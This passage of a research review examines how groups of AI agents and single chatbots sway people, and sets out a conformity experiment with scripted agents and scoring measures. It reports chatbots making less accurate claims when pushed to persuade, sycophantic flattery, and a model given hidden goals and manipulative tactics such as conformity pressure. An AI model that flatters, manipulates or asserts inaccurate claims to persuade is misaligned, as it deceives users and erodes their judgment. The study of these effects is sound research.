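| Friendly chat first, then persuaded | +0.27 | No |
| No chat, persuaded | −0.16 | No |
| Friendly chat first, never persuaded | −0.36 | Yes |

The paper's title is therefore misleading. People changed their attitudes more when Yuu gave in than when Yuu held out, by 0.63 points among those who had chatted with it first. But adding a persuaded Yuu did not change attitudes significantly more than leaving Yuu out. The clearest effect was that an unconvinced Yuu made the persuader less effective, much as a dissenter helps people resist a majority.

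People's ratings of how far they had accepted the advice jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, while rereading it. They had also practised judging whether an AI had accepted persuasion at the start of the session, so many could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. Some of the jump may also have been a recovery, since Yuu's doubts had kept acceptance low in the first two turns.

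The measure of attitude change is also flawed because the questions before and after the conversation were different. Before it, participants said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said how often they would like to eat three meals a day or whether they would like to consider balance. Someone who already wanted to eat better could appear to have changed without being persuaded. The total change is therefore meaningless as a measure of persuasion, but the flaw affects all the groups, so comparisons between them are still useful.

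People who had a friendly chat with Yuu before it was persuaded changed their attitudes 0.43 points more than those who did not, although they did not find the persuader more convincing. The chat was about exercise, sleep or cleaning, so it gave them no new evidence about food. The larger change is consistent with people going along with an agent because they like it. But the chat also focused on the lifestyle habit that each person had rated lowest, and talking about it may have made them keener to improve their habits in general.

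### Evidence or social pressure

Researchers disagree about why people follow groups of AI agents. Song and colleagues argue that people feel pressure to fit in but don't treat the agents' agreement as evidence, because they see the agents as one system repeating itself. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that, when there is a right answer, people treat agreement among AIs like agreement among experts.

Tsuchiya and Baba base their argument partly on correlations between how often people switched and how intelligent or pushy they found the AI. This is weak support, because only 3 of the 18 correlations were significant and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. Their other results are more persuasive. Average ratings of pressure from the AI stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 and did not rise with the size of the panel.

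Making the advisers more human-like had little effect either. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers faces, names and a conversational style, and tested them on 88 new people. Across the three tasks, they switched to the panel's answer about 2 percentage points more often than people with plain advisers (95 percent confidence interval about −5 to 10). If people mainly wanted the advisers' approval, human-like advisers should have had more influence. The result matches what Kyrlitsias and colleagues found for eye contact from virtual characters.

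Lee and Lee's results also favour informational influence, because unanimous agents had more effect on questions of fact than on questions of value. Song and colleagues found a shift on social issues, but it came from the topic of video games, where the survey asked whether games contribute to violence, which is partly a question of fact. The number of agents made no difference on the topic of self-driving cars, where the questions were mostly about what the law should allow. The distinction between fact and value may explain why the two experiments seem to conflict, but with only two topics this is a guess.

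The best explanation so far is that people follow groups of text agents mainly because they think the agents are likely to be right. The comments about feeling left out and the effect of the friendly chat suggest that social pressure may also contribute. None of the four experiments tested this directly by varying whether the agents would see the user's final answer.

Treating agreement among agents as evidence can be a mistake even when each agent is fairly accurate. Agents running on the same model are likely to share its errors, and agents that read each other's messages may copy each other's errors. *Who Has the Final Say?* (Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o almost always gave in when eight partners unanimously disagreed with it in a simulated hiring task.

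### Agents that pose as people

Participants in all four experiments knew they were dealing with AI, so the results may not apply to coordinated social media accounts that pretend to be human. Lee and Lee mention an attempt to study such accounts on Reddit, which the researchers withdrew after a public backlash over their use of undisclosed AI.

AI agents that pass as people could have more influence than openly artificial ones, because apparent strangers who agree look like independent witnesses, whereas several agents on one screen may look like copies. *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions* (2026) reports three studies in which people conformed more to groups that answered quickly, apparently because quick answers make people look more confident. Speed mattered more when the group was human than when it consisted of robots. An AI account that passes as a person might gain the same advantage,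 since its operator can choose how fast it replies.

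## How far a single chatbot's influence is social pressure

Most people who use conversational AI talk to one chatbot at a time. A single chatbot can't form a majority, so it can exert conformity pressure in the strict sense only by reporting a consensus among other people. It may still exert other kinds of social pressure, and large experiments show that one chatbot can change people's opinions. It seems to do so mainly by supplying information, but no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of information from the effect of pressure.

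### How one chatbot could apply pressure

The simplest way for a single chatbot to exert social pressure is to say that most people agree with the view it is presenting. For example, a chatbot arguing for a four-day working week might say that most workers want one. That claim could have both informational and normative influence.

A chatbot can also speak as an authority, so that the user defers to it without judging its arguments. This is also informational influence.

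Repeated disagreement may also explain why some people give in. Someone who has rejected the same point four times may concede just to end the argument. Some of the Swedish teenagers who gave in to the robot while debating geometry may have done so for this reason.

Finally, people may be reluctant to disagree with a chatbot they feel they have a relationship with. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may agree with it to avoid disappointing it, which would be normative influence without a group.

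Measuring opinions before and after a conversation can't show whether these kinds of pressure or good arguments changed them. Experiments that varied the chatbot's tactics provide more useful evidence.

### Claims about other people compared with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiments. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

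The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. With the basic prompt, the model only had to be as persuasive as possible. With the norms prompt, it had to show that other people agreed with the position, especially people important or similar to the user. With the information prompt, it had to focus on facts and evidence.

The next table compares the prompts, using the supplementary results of Hackenburg and colleagues. The last column counts the claims that a fact-checker could verify:

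| Prompt | Difference from basic prompt, all studies | Difference from basic prompt, third study | Claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 points | +2.8 points | 21.8 |
| Any mix of strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Parliamentary debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic | – | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the user's moral values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
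| Listening first | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Compared with the control group, the basic prompt shifted opinions by 8.3 points and the information prompt by 10.6. The norms prompt shifted opinions about as much as the basic one, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of about −0.4 to 0.5 points.

This is surprising because the norms prompt also produced more factual claims than the basic prompt. In the third study it produced almost as many as the debate prompt, yet the debate prompt shifted opinions by 2.1 points more (95 percent confidence interval about 1.2 to 3.0). The researchers don't report what the claims were about, but many of those from the norms prompt were probably about public opinion, such as poll results. If so, learning what others thought moved people less than other kinds of information did.

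Claims that most people hold a view could still have an effect despite this result. In a short conversation, each such claim replaces something else the chatbot could have said. If the claim and what it replaced were equally persuasive, the norms prompt and the basic prompt would perform equally well. Models with the basic prompt could also mention public opinion. A better test would give everyone the same arguments and tell a random half that most people agree.

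The setting probably also weakened any wish to fit in. Participants gave their ratings in an online survey, and the people whose opinions the chatbot described would never see those ratings. For the first conversations, the researchers chose issues with moderate public support, so the models could not truthfully claim the unanimity that gave Asch's majorities much of their influence.

*A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* describes a small exploratory test on people who disagreed with statements about COVID-19 rules and vaccines. A robot character's appeal to the majority seemed to backfire, while an appeal to authority seemed to work, but there were too few of these participants to draw a conclusion about either tactic.

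### Facts or the appearance of expertise

Across the prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all their experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that AI companies had trained for release.

Some of the other 56 percent may come from the quality of the arguments or the model's tone, so it shouldn't all be attributed to social pressure. The figure also describes differences between conditions rather than what the effect is made up of. If every chatbot exerted the same social pressure, that pressure would explain none of the variation, however strong it was.

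The claims also did not have to be true. The information prompt made a March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive but reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. In *AIhub*'s report on this research and a related study of voters, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), co-author David Rand likewise attributes the chatbots' influence to their many factual claims, which "aren't necessarily accurate".

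A chatbot that gives many facts might persuade people because each fact is a reason to change their mind, or because the facts make the chatbot look like an expert. Prompts that led people to rate a conversation as more informative were also more persuasive, which is consistent with both explanations. Either way, the influence is informational. This matches the evidence from robots and groups of agents, which people seem to follow mainly when they think the machines are well informed.

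In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts by telling some chatbots not to use them. They ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

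*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that these conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters after about six minutes.

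In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot that supported him. The rise was 2.5 points when the chatbot used no facts, so about two thirds of the shift depended on facts.

That estimate is less reliable than it seems. Barring the chatbots from citing facts did not significantly weaken those that supported Mark Carney, Poilievre's Liberal opponent, and in Poland it had no significant effect on vote choice for either candidate. The 2.5 points that remained may not reflect social pressure either, because a chatbot can make a good argument about values without citing facts.

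The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put some of them on their guard. Others may have responded to social pressure from the researchers rather than the chatbot, by guessing what the researchers hoped to find and going along with it, as a few of Asch's participants did.

### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

Adults conform more to people than to robots on easy questions, so if social pressure were a large part of persuasion, one might expect people to persuade better than machines. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference. Language models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (P = .53), but results varied widely between studies.

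This average is now out of date, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments and 53,977 people. That meta-analysis also found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, although AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

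Newer models have become more persuasive than even expert humans in text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters did slightly better after studying the AI's methods and practising against it, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

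In the first experiment, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then restricted the AI to similar lengths and delays, which reduced its effect by 4.2 points and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restricted AI had as many turns in each conversation as the unrestricted one, so it had about as many chances to repeat its disagreement. Repetition is therefore unlikely to explain the 4.2-point difference between them. The loss of information is a better explanation, although quick replies may also have made the unrestricted AI look more confident.

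The human debaters may have exerted more social pressure than the AI but made weaker arguments, so the tie doesn't prove that being human adds nothing to persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. AI therefore influences what people do as well as what they say in a survey. But people sometimes give to charity because refusing is uncomfortable, so donations alone don't show whether people were persuaded or pressured.

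### Chatbots that agree with the user

Many chatbots flatter their users by agreeing with them or praising their ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. This is almost the reverse of conformity, since the chatbot goes along with the person. Flattery can make people more certain of a view they already hold, but it gives them no reason to abandon it. A test that counts only how often people give up their first answer would miss this increase in certainty.

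*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that flattering chatbots could harm users' judgment, and that users trusted these chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. A chatbot that agrees with users at first might therefore have more influence when it later disagrees.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between flattery and persuasion in an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Most of them spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold one of these positions or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model.

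Compared with the control group, opinions on an 11-point scale moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite view. A model with no assigned position still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

A second AI system analysed the transcripts and detected the model flattering users in about nine out of ten conversations. Flattery was not associated with opinion change (P = .84), and Frantzi and colleagues conclude that it affected how people experienced the conversation but not what they came to believe.

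The evidence is too weak to support the second half of that conclusion. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations contained no flattery, leaving few to compare with the rest. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, which includes effects as large as the entire shift towards "too far". The researchers also did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered some kinds of people more than others.

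People who received flattery did rate the model as more persuasive, more pleasant and closer to their own views. Their ratings of its persuasiveness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether their opinions changed.

Social pressure may also have come from the experiment's topic. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that feminism carries strong progressive norms, so some people may have moved towards the answer they thought was more acceptable. This could help explain why the model was more persuasive when arguing one side, although it also gave more evidence for that side and dodged fewer objections.

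A stronger test would randomly assign people to chatbots that agree, stay neutral or disagree. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses this comparison in two of its studies to separate the effect of praise from the effect of avoiding criticism. Researchers could then have all three chatbots present the same argument on a new topic to see whether earlier agreement makes the argument more persuasive.

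### Relationships, human-likeness and resistance

None of these one-to-one persuasion experiments varied the length of a person's relationship with the chatbot while keeping the arguments fixed. Most conversations lasted minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about companion chatbots that people talk to every day.

The nearest evidence comes from the "listening first" prompt in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The model drew out the user's views before arguing, as a canvasser might do to build rapport. It was 1.5 points less persuasive with this prompt than with the basic one, probably because it had less time to present its case. Rapport did not make up for the lost arguments within nine minutes, but it might over several months.

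Sasaki and Inaba tested a friendly chat, and Tsuchiya and Baba tested human-like advisers, but both studies used more than one agent. They therefore don't show whether a single friendly or human-like chatbot would persuade people more than a plain one making the same arguments.

There is clearer evidence that people resist a chatbot they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT had the same persuasion instructions in every group, but it was less persuasive when the researchers made it seem politically biased.

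This nearly keeps the arguments fixed, although the model's replies still depended on what each person wrote. The drop could mean that people thought a biased chatbot was less likely to be right, or that they did not want to side with a political opponent.

### What share social pressure could explain

Comparing a conversation with a written message gives a rough upper limit for some kinds of pressure, because a reader has nobody to argue with or disappoint. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and talking to the model added 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Reading alone therefore produced about two thirds of the conversation's effect.

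If a conversation includes everything that makes the message persuasive, repeated disagreement and rapport can account for at most the remaining third. Their share is probably much smaller, because a conversation also provides more information and answers the user's objections. In other experiments, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which would leave even less for social pressure to explain.

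The advantage of conversation over a written message also seems to have faded. According to the supplementary results of Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions a month later still differed from the control group's by 3.2 points after a conversation with GPT-4o and by 3.0 points after the written message. The difference between the two is uncertain by about two points either way. Public compliance would produce a temporary extra shift, but people may also have forgotten the additional arguments.

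This limit does not cover claims about a majority or appeals to authority, since a written message can contain both. The norms prompt can't show how much of the pressure comes from claims about other people, because it also changed the rest of the conversation. Data from short political chats can't be used to estimate the pressure within a long relationship. For brief conversations with one chatbot, the most defensible estimate is that the exchange itself adds a small amount of social pressure, while the share due to claims about other people is unknown.

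## Designing a test that isolates conformity

Conformity pressure comes from agreement, so a test of it should vary whether several agents agree and keep everything else the same, including what the agents write, how much they write and how they look. Few of the experiments on AI did this.

### Decide which claim to test

A model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone instructs it to sway people, is weak evidence of how it affects people in ordinary use, under its normal instructions. The reverse is also true. A model that can shift people's answers when instructed to may never try to in a normal product, and a set of otherwise harmless assistants may mislead users because they all make the same mistake.

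*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In two conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, but they told it to use manipulative tactics in only one of them. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

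An AI judge searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including social conformity pressure. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when the researchers had asked the model to be manipulative and 8.8 percent when they had not. Yet people's beliefs and actions often changed about equally under both sets of instructions. How often a model applies pressure therefore doesn't show how well the pressure works, so a test should measure both.

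Neither condition represents ordinary use, because the model had a hidden goal in both. To test ordinary use, researchers could run several agents on a product's normal instructions, ask them questions with known answers, and record how often they all make the same mistake. They could then randomly assign users to see either one agent's answer or all the agents' answers.

A test with fixed scripts can't support either claim about a particular model, because the researchers write every message. It measures how people respond when agents agree. Scripts are still the best place to start because they give researchers the most control. If agreement has an effect, researchers can repeat the test with messages the model writes.

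### Choose the task

The same change of answer can mean different things in different tasks:

| Task | What a shift means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fact or perception, such as matching lines | The person gave up an answer they could see or already knew, so social pressure is a likely cause | Adults rarely follow machines on such questions, so a small test may find nothing |
| Uncertain fact or estimate, such as the calories in a meal | The person may have sensibly treated the agents' answers as evidence | Reasonable trust and social pressure look the same |
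| Moral or political opinion | The person's stated view moved towards the agents' view | There is no right answer, and people often change their answers without any influence |

A good test uses factual questions that most people answer correctly but few are certain about. Most people then start with a correct answer that the AI could lead them to abandon, and they have some reason to listen to it. Tsuchiya and Baba chose prediction tasks that people would get right 60 to 70 percent of the time without help. For two-option questions, 70 to 90 percent is a better target because half of all guesses will be right by chance.

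Researchers should measure the questions' difficulty in a pilot study and then recruit new people for the experiment. Without a pilot, the baseline error rate may be too high, as it probably was for the hard lines in Beckner and colleagues' study.

Inventing the subject matter, as Akbulut and colleagues did with food supplements, prevents participants from looking up the answers. But it also means the test can't measure whether people give up something they already knew.

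### Build the conditions

Each comparison below changes one feature of the test:

| Condition | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| One agent giving all the arguments | Answering alone | The effect of one agent's opinion and arguments |
| Three agents sharing the same arguments | One agent giving all of them | The effect of agreement |
| Three agents giving bare answers | One agent giving a bare answer | The effect of agreement without arguments |
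| Four agents that agree and one that dissents, all giving bare answers | Three agents that agree, giving bare answers | The effect of breaking unanimity when the majority still leads by three votes |
| Final answers that the agents will see | Final answers that they won't see | Normative influence |
| Agents with a human label | The same agents with an AI label | The effect of believing that people are answering |
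| Agents that are wrong | Agents that are right | Whether people can tell bad advice from good |

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared conditions that differed in several ways at once. They gave 18 moral dilemmas to 165 adults in Russia. Some participants answered alone, and some joined a video call with six human confederates. Others heard a recorded robotic voice, presented as an AI, that gave either bare answers or answers with a sentence or two of reasoning.

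The researchers conclude that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did. But the human group had six members while the AI was a single voice, and people saw the humans on video but only heard the AI. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the source being human. Comparing the AI that gave reasons with the AI that didn't is cleaner, but it measures the effect of arguments rather than conformity.

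The paper describes the conformity score as the distance between a participant's answers and the control group's, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity. But the confederates and the AI opposed the control group's answers, so a smaller distance should mean less conformity. Either the description is wrong or the groups are ranked in reverse order.

Most usefully, the experiment had participants say each answer aloud and then write an answer on a private form. Spoken answers differed from written ones 56 percent of the time in the human group, 2.6 percent with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8 percent with the AI that didn't. This suggests that participants often complied publicly with people but almost never with a single AI. Nobody has run the same check with several AI agents.

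A researcher with little money should keep four conditions:

- answering alone
- one agent giving all the arguments, with final answers it won't see
- three agents sharing those arguments, with final answers they won't see
- three agents sharing those arguments, with final answers they will see

Each participant who sees agents can face both right and wrong ones, so comparing the two requires no extra participants. Conditions with bare answers, dissenters or human labels mainly help explain an effect of agreement, so researchers can leave them out until a test has found that effect.

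### A worked example: a health quiz with three chat agents

This example tests whether adults give up correct answers more often when three AI agents agree than when one agent gives the same reasons. The quiz has 18 questions with two options each. One could be whether raw red peppers or raw oranges contain more vitamin C by weight (red peppers do). The researchers leave out topics such as medicines and doses, where a participant who quits early and never learns the right answer could come to harm.

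For each question, the researchers write three messages supporting each option. Each message is about 25 words long and states the answer with one reason for it. For oranges, the reasons could be that people often recommend them for vitamin C, that one orange provides most of an adult's daily needs, and that sailors once ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy. All three are true but none settles the question, so the agents can argue for the wrong answer without inventing evidence.

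In the three-agent conditions, each agent sends one message. In the one-agent condition, a single agent sends all three messages, with the same wording, order and delays. It repeats its answer in each message, so people in every agent condition read the answer equally often. No agent comments on the others, because a single agent could not send such a message.

The agents answer the first two questions correctly, which gives participants a reason to trust them. For each participant, the software then randomly picks eight of the other 16 questions for the agents to get wrong. The agents are therefore right about each of these questions for some people and wrong for others, so the questions themselves can't explain a difference between the effects of right and wrong advice, though they could in Tsuchiya and Baba's comparison of unanimous and split panels. Participants don't learn the correct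 answers until the end, because otherwise they would lose trust in the agents as the mistakes added up.

The session runs as follows:

1. The participant reads that the study concerns a health quiz, that some people will see advice from AI agents that can make mistakes, and that the researchers will explain some details afterwards. After agreeing to take part, the participant answers a few questions about the rules. Tsuchiya and Baba admitted only people who got all such questions right. Doing this before assigning conditions prevents the exclusions from making the groups different.
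2. The software assigns the participant to one of the four conditions. It works through blocks of eight places, two for each condition in random order, and uses separate blocks for younger and older adults. This keeps the groups similar in size and, unlike those in Song and colleagues' experiment, in age.
3. For each question, the participant gives a private first answer and rates their confidence in it. This reveals which correct answers the person could lose. It will probably make the shift smaller, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard, but it affects every condition.
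4. The participant reads the three messages. People in the alone condition read three equally long messages on an unrelated health topic, so they have as much time to reconsider.
5. A notice tells participants with agents whether the agents will see their final answer. The participant then answers. If the agents can see the answer, one of them sends a neutral acknowledgement.
6. After the last question, the agents leave the chat and the participant answers all the questions again on a plain page. Someone who was only complying may return to their first answer, although a wish to look consistent could prevent this.
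7. The participant answers questions about the study's purpose, the number of agents and who could see the answers. The researchers then explain the study and give the correct answers. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz for this step, which is a good way to check that people have understood.

Suppose that people gave the wrong final answer on 15 percent of critical trials when alone, 25 percent with one agent, 31 percent with three agents that could not see the person's answers, and 35 percent with three that could. One agent's opinion and reasons would then account for 10 percentage points of the increase, agreement among the agents for 6, and the person's answers being visible to them for 4.

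The last 4 points would be normative influence, but they might not require a group, because people may dislike contradicting even one agent that can see their answer. If there is money for more conditions, the first to add is therefore one in which a single agent sees the final answers.

### When participants guess the purpose

People who realise that a study is about conformity may go along to help the researchers, or resist to prove their independence. Jackson, Messick and Stricker (1966), in *Suspicion of Deception*, asked people about two conformity tests, a simulated version of Asch's group and a questionnaire that reported made-up opinions of other people. Many suspected that both were meant to test whether others would influence their answers.

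The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis in which only 13 percent of studies that used deception reported asking participants whether they were suspicious. *The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) provides a four-item questionnaire that measures how well participants think they knew the hypothesis. The questionnaire should come after the last answer and before the debriefing, together with an open question about the study's purpose.

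Everyone should get the suspicion questions, including people who answered alone, whose answers show how much suspicion there would have been without agents. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study that asked more than 600 people about suspicion even though nobody had deceived them.

It is better to keep participants who guessed the study's purpose in the main analysis. Three agents making the same error may arouse more suspicion than one, so excluding suspicious participants would remove more people from the three-agent conditions and could leave only the most trusting. A secondary analysis can report the results without them, because if suspicion is a problem, the effect of agreement may be much larger or smaller among those who guessed the purpose.

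A stronger check is to tell a random part of each group what the researchers expect to find. If this doesn't change the effect of agreement, participants' guesses about the hypothesis probably don't matter much. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for bias from such guesses with more than 12,000 people and argued that online survey experiments are fairly resistant to it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) found no such bias among 2,254 people.

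*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* is less reassuring. It pooled 252 results from 52 studies that told participants the hypothesis or gave them a similarly open hint. This moved responses towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect in a new study could plausibly range from 0.46 away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard correction and need to run the check in their own experiment.

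### When live agents' wording drifts

An agent that writes its own messages may argue better in one condition than in another. Sasaki and Inaba analysed the phrases that Yuu, their persuadable agent, used most often. After a friendly chat with the participant, Yuu accepted the advice with phrases such as "getting excited", whereas without the chat it more often used phrases such as "feel at ease". The chat may therefore have increased attitude change partly by making Yuu's messages more enthusiastic, rather than by making people like Yuu more.

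To detect such drift, researchers should save every message and compare the conditions on length, number of claims and confidence. They can also remove the agents' names and ask people to guess which condition each set of messages came from. If the guesses are better than chance, the wording differs between conditions.

*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) presents flexible, interactive messages as an advantage of using language models in experiments. Such messages are more realistic, but participants no longer all read the same thing. Song and colleagues mixed scripted arguments with live replies as a compromise, and told GPT-4 to keep its acknowledgements to about 20 words. Researchers would have even more control if they had the model write several versions of each message in advance, checked them, and used the same set in every condition.

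### When one condition contains more text

Three agents that each explain their answer will normally give more reasons than one agent would. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) found that six arguments changed opinions more than two among people who expected to discuss the topic later. If an experiment lets each agent add its own arguments, researchers could easily mistake this effect for conformity.

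Researchers should match the text across conditions before running the test. Adjusting for word count afterward is a poor substitute, because longer messages may also contain better reasons. If they have already run a test with unequal text, they can add a condition in which one agent sends everything the three agents sent. If the gap between the one-agent and three-agent conditions then disappears, the extra text probably caused it. They should also compare reading times, since people may skim three messages from one agent but read each message from three agents carefully.

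### When the interface pushes people to agree

Song and colleagues measured opinions on a six-point scale with no neutral option so that participants would take a side. Someone with no opinion had to choose 3 or 4, and moving from one to the other looks like changing sides. If this is a problem, people in the alone condition will also switch often between the two middle points. A neutral option or a separate confidence rating would reduce these switches.

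In the same experiment, at least two of the people who felt pressure from three agents mentioned the host's announcement that the others all agreed. Researchers could measure the announcement's effect by including it for a random half of the people with three agents. If only that half feels or gives in to pressure, the announcement is responsible, and agreement alone may have little effect.

Buttons can have a similar effect. If disagreeing takes an extra click or a written explanation, some people will agree to save time. This would raise agreement even when the agents are right, probably most among people who answer quickly.

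The control condition can also put pressure on people. For the health topics, Akbulut and colleagues presented the control group's cards as reviews from a focus group. These cards were unusually persuasive, and people who read them were more likely to become surer of their view than people who talked to a model that had not been told to manipulate them. The researchers suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views and search results on the cards for other topics. The control group in a conformity test should therefore not see anyone else's opinion.

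## Scoring the shift and choosing the sample size

For each question, the health quiz records a first answer, a final answer and a later one on a plain page. Researchers can score these answers in several ways, and two reasonable scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. Before recruiting anyone, they also need to decide the smallest effect they want to be able to detect.

### The judge-advisor procedure

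The quiz follows the judge-advisor procedure, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and then gives a final answer. Psychologists used it to study human advice long before anyone applied it to AI, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). It is now close to standard in experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times. Of the 22 reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 collected an answer before showing the advice.

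If a study doesn't record the user's answer before showing the AI's, a shared mistake can look like influence. Suppose a user already believes, wrongly, that oranges contain more vitamin C than red peppers, and the AI gives the same answer. The user's final answer will match the AI's, but the AI didn't change it. The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, still counts this as reliance. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) calls switching a stricter measure because people can only switch to the AI's answer if they initially disagreed with it.

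### Five measures of change

The table below gives the formula for each measure. The three examples with counts come from one imaginary user who disagreed with the AI on 15 questions. The AI was right on eight of them and the user was right on the other seven.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed opinion change | Final rating − first rating, with the sign reversed if the AI argues for a lower rating | From 40 to 52 when the AI argues for a higher rating: +12 |
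| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements | 6 ÷ 15 = 40% |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | From 150 to 155 after advice of 163: 5 ÷ 13 = 0.38 |
| Reliance on correct advice | Switches to the AI's right answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
| Self-reliance | Right first answers that the user kept ÷ disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% |

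The formulas for the switch fraction and the last two measures follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). The weight-of-advice example comes from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022).

Signed opinion change suits opinion ratings. Absolute change ignores direction and can never be negative, so ordinary wavering looks like influence. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which uses the same three conditions as Lee and Lee's experiment, plots both measures.

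The switch fraction suits questions with a few fixed options, but papers define it differently. *Knowing About Knowing* divides the number of switches by the number of disagreements, while Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions. If the imaginary user answered 50 questions, disagreed with the AI on 15 and switched on six, the switch fraction would be 40 percent by the first definition and 12 percent by the second. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which denominator each one uses.

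Weight of advice suits numerical estimates, such as the calories in a meal. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if the person adopts it completely. When the first estimate is already close to the advice, the formula divides by the small gap between them and can give absurd results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this by excluding cases where the gap is less than five units and limiting all values to the range from 0 to 1.

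That cut introduces its own bias, because it turns every move away from the advice into a 0. Suppose people ignore the advice but waver at random, so that half their values are 0.2 and half are −0.2. The true average is 0, but the cut raises it to 0.1. To estimate how much of the score comes from wavering, researchers can take a control group that sees no advice and score it as though it had.

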